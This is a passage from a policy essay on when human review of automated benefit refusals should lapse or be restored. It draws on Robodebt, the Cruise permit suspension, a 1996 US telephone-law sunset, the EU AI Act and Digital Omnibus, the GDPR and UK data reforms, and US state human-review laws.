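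Robodebt recipients had to prove the department wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Joel Townsend of Monash Law Clinics said in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* that the scheme shifted the onus of proof from the agency to recipients. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

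Many of Robodebt's errors were visible early because recipients complained publicly, whereas Horizon's were hidden. In February 2017 an official warned Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, of "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated that year. The national science agency's data unit reported on error rates in the tax data, but the Royal Commission considered the report of limited use because somebody had accidentally supplied faulty data.

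The scheme nevertheless ran in various versions until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* dates the scheme's formal end to May 2020. According to NACC (2026), a report by the national anti-corruption commission, cabinet had approved Robodebt as a measure in the 2015–16 budget. Later budgets expanded it. Ministers who ended the scheme would have had to give up savings they had already announced, which helps explain the delay.

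Robodebt is weaker evidence against a well-designed performance-triggered sunset than it may seem, because the department didn't remove its officers' checks on the basis of a demanding test. An independent assessor who phoned 500 recipients during the pilot would quickly have found that averaging gave wrong results for people with irregular earnings. Better testing could have prevented the mistake but would have done little to help the department admit it later.

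Horizon and Robodebt are also famous partly because they lasted so long. If an agency reduced review, noticed a problem and restored review within a month, the episode would not lead to a royal commission. The two scandals prove that lock-in can happen and do great damage, but a legislature can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

### Colonoscopies after the arrival of AI

The evidence on loss of skill comes mostly from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how well experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a tool after their centres had introduced it.

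The doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28% of unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived, and in about 22% of those they did unaided in the three months afterwards. This drop would mean that about 60 in every 1,000 patients had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would previously have found.

That reading assumes the tool caused the drop, which the study can't prove. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired doctors may miss more adenomas. Even if the tool did cause the drop, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from less than two percentage points to more than ten.

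The result is still a reason for caution because the change came so quickly, and in doctors who had years of experience and were still performing colonoscopies with and without AI. A benefits official who has spent two years approving a small sample of refusals may have lost more skill than the doctors did. But checking a document is different from searching a moving image, and an official can stop to look up a rule.

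Regular practice is an inexpensive precaution. Since 2013, the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, partly to maintain the pilots' skills. Benefits officials could similarly decide some of their sampled claims before seeing the system's answer. The office would then know how well its reserve reviewers could do the job if it suddenly needed them.

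### Cruise and California's permits

California has shown that a regulator can restore human oversight quickly. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial operation, with immediate effect.

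The DMV could do this because each stage of testing and operation has its own permit. It left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, which returned the company to an earlier stage without banning its cars. The state didn't need new legislation or proof that Cruise's whole fleet was dangerous. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

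Three weeks is much shorter than Robodebt's four years or more, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. A crash on a city street has witnesses, and police and ambulance crews write reports, whereas a wrongful benefit refusal is a letter to one person. Cruise's passengers could take another taxi, and the state had not built the company's revenue into its budget. Human control was also quick to restore, because the company could keep its cars parked until it had drivers.

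Even then, the DMV needed the full video, which Cruise had at first failed to show it. A regulator can act within weeks only if it finds out what happened. The DMV's later order against Waymo was narrower, covering only freeways, where the problem had arisen.

A fast return to human control can also do harm. Waymo's researchers have published comparisons covering tens of millions of driverless miles, in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar roads. Waymo has an interest in that result, which depends on the human drivers and roads chosen for comparison and doesn't cover heavy trucks. But if the comparison is broadly right, a regulator that replaced Waymo's cars with human drivers after every alarming incident would cause more injuries. Waymo's record therefore supports suspending only the part of the service that has gone wrong.

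### Drafting a reinstatement clause

The benefits clause needs a provision that restores full review before the obstacles described above have time to build up. It should name the warning signs in advance, because an agency that has to admit failure in general terms will usually find a reason to wait. For an office that issues about 4,000 refusals a month and checks 400 of them at random, the signs and responses might look like this:

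| Warning sign | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| Investigators find nine or more wrong refusals in the month's sample | Officials read every refusal before it goes out |
| The share of successful appeals for one benefit doubles over three months | Officials read every refusal of that benefit |
| The provider reports a fault or changes the software without a new test | Officials read every refusal that the fault or change could affect |
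| A wrong refusal contributes to an eviction or serious illness | Officials read similar refusals while an independent team investigates |

The thresholds are a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting real problems. If investigators recognise every error, a monthly sample of 400 has about a 2% chance of setting off the first alarm when 1% of refusals are wrong, and about an 85% chance when 3% are. At the 1% error rate, the office would have about a one in five chance of returning to full review unnecessarily over a year. That seems acceptable for a benefits office, provided that a false alarm leads to a few weeks of extra work and not a permanent return to the old system.

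Warning signs help only if people are available to respond to them. The office could keep three trained officials to hear appeals, investigate the sample and practise deciding claims unaided. If they dropped their other work in an emergency, they could read about 315 of the 1,000 refusals each week. The law should specify what happens to the remaining 685. It could require the office to hold those refusal letters until an official had read them, and to continue existing payments in the meantime. New claimants might receive a provisional payment. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to, but the office could restore protection the same day without first hiring seven more people.

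A legislature could pay for this reserve by setting aside part of the wages saved each year, so that the finance ministry doesn't treat the whole saving as permanent. Contracts with providers should state that full review may return at any time without compensation to the provider.

The duty to report incidents must continue after the reviewers leave. The provider should report known faults directly to the regulator and give it complete logs and recordings, with penalties for leaving anything out. Officials need a way to report concerns without going through managers who are responsible for the savings. The agency should have to publish every appeal decision that finds a fault in the system, with the claimant's name removed, so other claimants and their lawyers can find it.

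The regulator needs the power to restore human review before hearing the company's objections, as the DMV did with Cruise. That power should cover a single benefit, region or software version as well as the whole system.

The clause should also instruct courts not to treat a passed assessment as evidence that any particular refusal was correct. If a claimant raises a plausible objection, the agency should have to disclose the system's known faults and show that they didn't affect the decision. Otherwise a tribunal could presume from the assessment that the system worked correctly, much as criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed since 2000 that computers work correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

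Restoring review protects only future claimants. The agency must also reopen any refusals the fault may have affected, without waiting for people to appeal, and it can do this only if it has kept the records. It should keep them for at least the longest time a fault could reasonably go unnoticed, plus the time needed to reopen the cases.

A reinstatement clause should also say how the restored review ends. Otherwise, full review might continue for years because no official wanted to be the one who ended it. If the alarm was false, the office could return to sampling once investigators had checked enough cases to rule out a serious problem. If the alarm was real, the provider should have to fix the fault and the system should have to pass a new assessment.

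## Whether oversight should fall automatically or only by a fresh decision

Suppose the assessor's report on the benefits system reaches the regulator in March. The system has passed, but the assessor notes that it did worse on claimants with irregular work histories. Somebody at the regulator should investigate this before officials stop reading most refusals, but the person responsible resigned in February. Whether officials keep reading those refusals now depends on the default the legislature wrote into the law years earlier.

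### Three defaults

The legislature could have chosen an automatic lapse, in which human review falls to 10% of refusals 60 days after the system passes assessment unless the regulator objects. It could have chosen an approval rule, under which officials keep reading every refusal until the regulator signs a decision to reduce review, as in two of Utah's newest medical pilots. Or it could have chosen a provisional lapse, in which review falls to 10% as soon as the system passes but returns to full after 12 months unless the regulator renews the reduction on fresh evidence.

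A prompt, well-staffed and independent regulator would get similar results from all three, because it would stop bad systems in time and release good ones from human review soon after they passed.

Suppose the regulator takes six months longer than it should, and the office issues 1,000 refusals a week. Under the approval rule, officials spend 7,800 hours over those 26 weeks reading 900 refusals a week that they might have skipped. Under the automatic lapse, the office saves those hours but sends out 23,400 refusals unread. The table is based on the assumption that officials would have caught half of the errors, and it leaves out any correct refusals they would have overturned by mistake.

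| Share of refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals among the 23,400 | Errors officials would have caught | Hours of review per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 47 | 23 | 333 |
| 1% | 234 | 117 | 67 |
| 3% | 702 | 351 | 22 |

The approval rule is expensive if the system is as good as the one in the top row, and a regulator that is always late would waste a lot of public money. But the legislature can estimate the wage bill for a delay in advance, because it is the same in every row. It can't estimate the harm from a delay under an automatic lapse, because the delay harms the most claimants when the system is worse than its test suggested, and the regulator hasn't yet checked whether it is.

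Under a provisional lapse, if the regulator is late at the start of the year, review falls before anyone there has read the report. If it is late again twelve months later, full review returns even if the system has done well, and an office that has kept only one reviewer needs nine or ten. The minister will probably ask for an emergency extension. A provisional lapse therefore needs the same trained reserve as a reinstatement clause.

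A short-staffed regulator may never catch up. Suppose 12 systems pass each year and it can properly examine four. Under an automatic lapse, eight reductions a year take effect unexamined. Under an approval rule, eight more systems join the queue each year, and after three years 24 are waiting, some of them excellent. Under a provisional lapse, all 12 reductions begin unexamined, and a year later 12 renewals fall due along with 12 new cases. If the regulator examines four renewals and ignores the new cases, eight offices return to full review although nobody has found anything wrong with their systems. The regulator might instead renew all 12 without reading the files.

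The provisional lapse places the heaviest burden on the regulator, though it looks like the sensible compromise. A legislature could reduce that burden by requiring the first renewal after a year and later ones every three years, and by charging providers for the examination.

Industry pressure also works differently under each default. A company that wants an automatic lapse to go ahead needs the regulator to do nothing for 60 days, which leaves no document to criticise. Under an approval rule, officials may still give way, but they have to sign a decision, and the law can require them to publish reasons. Under a provisional lapse, the company has to persuade the regulator again at each renewal, and by then it has customers and savings to defend.

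There may also be pressure to keep human review. Officials who fear blame for the first bad refusal may never approve a reduction, and the reviewers' union may welcome that. An approval rule with a deadline would partly address this. The regulator would have to decide within 90 days and give reasons, and the agency could ask a court to order a decision if the regulator missed the deadline. Reviewers would keep reading every refusal in the meantime.

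### The telephone precedent

The US Congress wrote an automatic lapse into telephone law in 1996, and a court later ruled on what happens when the regulator lets the deadline pass. The mechanism is close to that of the benefits clause, although the case did not involve AI or human review.

The Bell companies controlled the local telephone networks in their regions, which long-distance carriers needed to reach their customers. An earlier antitrust settlement had barred the Bell companies from selling long-distance calls themselves. *AT&T Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how the Telecommunications Act of 1996 let them enter the long-distance market. For each state, a company had to show the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it met a checklist on competitors' access to its local network, and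 the FCC had to find that the company's entry was in the public interest.

A company that passed still had to follow safeguards against favouring its own long-distance business. Section 272 of the Communications Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Separate affiliate; safeguards*, required it to run that business through a separate affiliate with its own books, officers and employees, and to pay for an independent audit every two years. Most of these requirements "shall cease to apply" three years after approval unless the FCC extends the period. A few duties have no end date, such as connecting competitors as quickly as the company connects its own affiliate.

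Those three years are an improvement on the benefits clause, which reduces review as soon as the system passes. The FCC had time to see how each company behaved and to read at least one audit. But the checklist measured whether competitors could get access to the network when the company entered the market. Like the benefits clause's error rate, it didn't measure whether the safeguard was still useful.

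Congress had considered other defaults. The Senate's bill would have kept the safeguards and let the FCC grant exceptions where they weren't needed. The House's bill would have ended the separate-affiliate rule after 18 months, with no power to extend it. The compromise doubled the House's period and let the FCC extend it, but the safeguards would still end if the FCC did nothing.

Verizon won approval in New York on 22 December 1999. In 2002 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether to extend or replace the safeguards before they expired. AT&T, which then competed with the Bell companies in long distance, asked for at least three more years of safeguards nationwide because it believed the Bell companies still had too much market power. The FCC had reached no decision by 23 December 2002, when it announced that the safeguards had ended for Verizon in New York "by operation of law". Two commissioners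 dissented, saying the FCC had failed to consider whether the safeguards were still necessary.

AT&T argued in court that the FCC owed it a reasoned explanation. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, saying that Congress had ended the safeguards, so there was no FCC decision to explain or review. The judges noted that other parts of the Act end a rule only "when the Commission determines" that certain criteria have been met, and that Congress could have required such a determination here but didn't.

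A charity that thought the benefits regulator should have objected to a pass could face the same obstacle, with far less money for lawyers than AT&T had. The court left open whether the FCC had to answer a petition to extend the safeguards in a particular state, such as the one AT&T had filed for Texas. A benefits law could settle the point by requiring the regulator to give a reasoned answer to any objection it receives before human review lapses.

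The wording caused another dispute, over whether the safeguards ended state by state or company by company. The FCC found the wording unclear and decided on state by state. Under the other reading, Verizon's approval in New York would have started the sunset period for states it had not yet entered. A benefits law that covered several benefits or offices would invite the same argument unless it specified which others, if any, a pass in one also covered.

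The Bell companies were still regulated after the lapse. According to an FCC summary, a company that gave up its separate affiliate came under stricter "dominant carrier" rules, including price regulation. The Act also preserved the FCC's power to impose other safeguards. On 31 August 2007, more than four and a half years after the lapse in New York, the FCC adopted a lighter framework with "targeted safeguards" for Verizon, Qwest and AT&T (a Bell company that had bought the original AT&T and taken its name). The two commissioners who had dissented in 2002 wrote in a statement that the order "finally addresses" which rules should apply after the sunset. They also accepted that the market had changed a good deal.

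None of this proves that telephone customers suffered. The long gap was probably tolerable because stricter rules backed up the safeguards. The benefits clause has no comparable backup, so a legislature that wants an automatic lapse should first decide which duties will apply afterward.

### Research on temporary laws

Most research on sunset clauses concerns laws that legislators expect they will want to end. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, published a study of the clauses in COVID-19 legislation, where their main purpose was to ensure that restrictions lasted no longer than necessary. According to the study, sunset clauses protect democracy and legal certainty only if they are well drafted and come with a substantive review of the emergency law.

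The finding counts against an automatic lapse, since review of refusals can fall without anyone having looked at the evidence. It also counts against a careless provisional lapse. A renewal date achieves very little if the regulator renews the reduction just before the deadline because it has no reviewers left.

Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, makes a more general case for temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). When legislators don't know how a policy will turn out, a temporary law lets them act in stages and use what they learn when they decide again, though they must spend time on each renewal. Sofia Ranchordás, who has written widely on sunset clauses and experimental laws, defends both as ways for the law to keep up with innovation, and stresses evaluation. Their arguments favour a temporary reduction of human review over a permanent one based on a single test, because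 nobody would be bound to reconsider a permanent reduction.

Requiring renewal could increase or decrease lobbying. Each renewal gives companies another occasion to lobby and politicians another occasion to ask for donations. But a 12-month reduction in human review is worth less to a provider than a permanent one, so the provider has less reason to spend heavily on getting it.

Renewals will probably be harder to judge fairly than the first reduction, because by then the agency will have spent the savings. An independent assessor should therefore supply the evidence for each renewal, and the agency's satisfaction with the product should count for little.

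### Dates and tests in the AI Act

The EU recently had to choose between a fixed date and a condition for starting, rather than ending, its own oversight duties. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes the European Commission's original plan. The duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, would have begun some months after the Commission decided that adequate compliance support was in place. If it never made that decision, they would have begun anyway on fixed "longstop" dates.

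The EU's data protection authorities accepted that some delay might be justified, but warned that movable timelines could undermine legal certainty and affect fundamental rights. The European Parliament and Council's final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dropped the conditional start and kept the dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law took effect three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

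This delay doesn't depend on whether a system passes an assessment, and the treatment of older systems has even less to do with performance. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but other systems have no such deadline. A lender could therefore keep using a mediocre credit-scoring system launched in 2027 without the Act's oversight duty, while a much better system launched in 2028 would have to comply. The provider of the older system also has a reason not to redesign it.

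The longstop is still worth copying. A benefits law could set a date by which the regulator must decide on a pass, and state that full review continues if the regulator misses that date.

### Routes out of the AI Act's oversight duty

The AI Act contains several ways to narrow the duty for systems it would otherwise cover, and the Omnibus added one. They differ in who has to act.

| Provision | Who acts | What they must show | If no public authority acts |
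|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7(3) | The Commission | The listed use no longer poses a significant risk | The duty stays |
| Article 6(3) | The provider | The system does a limited task without significant risk | The provider's assessment stands |
| Article 2(13) | The Commission | Product law protects people at least as well | The duty stays |
| Article 14(3) | The provider and deployer | Oversight fits the risk, autonomy and context | Their judgement stands |
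| Article 112 | The Commission, then the legislators | The law needs changing | The duty stays |

Article 7(3) comes closest to a legislative sunset clause. The Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses any significant risk to fundamental rights, health or safety and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection. Removal would release every system with that use from the high-risk rules, including the bad ones, so excellent results from one benefits system wouldn't be enough to justify it.

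The criteria for judging risk include whether a human can override the system. A use might therefore look safe enough to remove from the high-risk list partly because people were overseeing it, but after the removal the Act would no longer require that oversight. The Commission would need evidence of how the systems performed without oversight, which is hard to collect while oversight is required.

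Nothing changes until the Commission adopts a legal act, but the act then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power to make such changes lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. The same power lets the Commission add uses to the list, so the automatic renewal can increase protection as well as reduce it.

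Article 6(3) works much more like an automatic lapse. A provider may conclude that its system isn't high-risk, despite having a listed use, because it only does something like a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The provider documents its assessment and registers the system, but doesn't need prior approval. The exemption depends on the kind of task, so a system can't qualify through accuracy alone. It also never covers systems that profile people, which would probably exclude the benefits system because it evaluates claimants' circumstances from their personal data.

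Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a working paper by a compliance consultant, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding an official who can't in practice overturn its output.

No authority approves these exemptions, so the register matters a good deal. The Commission had proposed to drop registration for exempt systems. Kennedys reports that the data protection authorities objected, partly because registration lets regulators see a doubtful claim before the system is in use. The final law kept the register but cut two of the required entries, including the provider's short summary of its grounds for the exemption. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but they have less information for deciding which ones to request.

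The new Article 2(13) concerns AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which don't include benefits systems. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it may limit the Act's requirements, including human oversight, because product law already gives equivalent protection. It will base this on a comparison of the two sets of legal rules rather than on a device's own test results.

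A test result could matter most directly under Article 14(3), which requires proportionate oversight. An agency with strong evidence about its system might reduce supervision without asking anyone, and a regulator could challenge the reduction only after finding out about it. Since Article 14 doesn't require review of every decision, the AI Act alone probably wouldn't stop a benefits office from checking only a 10% sample. The stricter duty in the invented example comes from the national benefits law.

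Article 112 requires the Commission to consider each year whether the high-risk list needs changing, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. These reviews partly address the complaint that oversight duties survive because nobody looks at them again, although the Commission could review the duties and propose no change. A report does not itself change the law, and amending Article 14 would require a new vote in Parliament and the Council.

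### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, described the change as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposed wording would have stated when an organisation may rely on a fully automated decision, and would have allowed the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

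Governments resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to remove the changes to the article's basic structure. An April draft then kept the prohibition but brought back the easier contract exception as a clarification. In May, the Cyprus presidency of the Council proposed another revision of the wider package, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Article 22 stays as it is unless the Council and Parliament agree to change it.

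Even the Commission's version would have done little to support a sunset triggered by performance. A benefits office relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which already existed. The Commission's version would have made the contract exception easier to use, but regardless of whether a company's system was accurate.

### The United Kingdom's new rules

The British government went further and considered abolishing Article 22. A taskforce recommended its removal in 2021, and the government consulted on the idea in *Data: A New Direction*. Most respondents opposed it, and the government dropped it in 2022.

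The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reverses the default by letting organisations make most significant decisions by automated means alone, provided that they tell the person affected and let that person comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, so a benefits office could more easily automate refusals of a housing benefit than of a disability benefit.

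These safeguards apply only if a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", and the Act lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful. They could require a reviewer to read the whole file, or accept a brief check of the system's recommendation. If they accepted the brief check, the decision would no longer count as solely automated, so the claimant would also lose the Act's right to human intervention afterwards.

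Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, though they can't normally amend them. This is an approval rule, since nothing changes until ministers act. But ministers don't have to show that any system has passed a test, or that the kind of check they accept catches mistakes. Planting errors of the kind described earlier would be a good way to test the check before Parliament votes.

### American states that require a human

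Several American states have added requirements for human review. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer's software can't do so alone. Arizona has adopted a similar rule requiring a medical director to review each such denial.

California's legislature also passed a bill that would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he shared the sponsor's concerns but thought the rules were too broad. His veto letter also cited overlap with new privacy regulations on notice, access to data and opting out, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses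 Act*.

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) reports that the legislature passed another version, SB 947, the following year and had sent it to the governor by 3 September 2026. The bill would prohibit employers from disciplining or firing anyone based solely on an automated system. If the system was the main evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. Employees could also find out that their employer had used AI and ask to see the data behind the decision.

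The duty in SB 947 depends on how heavily the employer relied on the software, whereas a performance-triggered sunset would depend on how good the software was. A test based on reliance makes sense for a dismissal, where the employee may have an explanation that the data don't contain. But it also lets employers dispute whether the system was the "main" evaluator or one influence among several.
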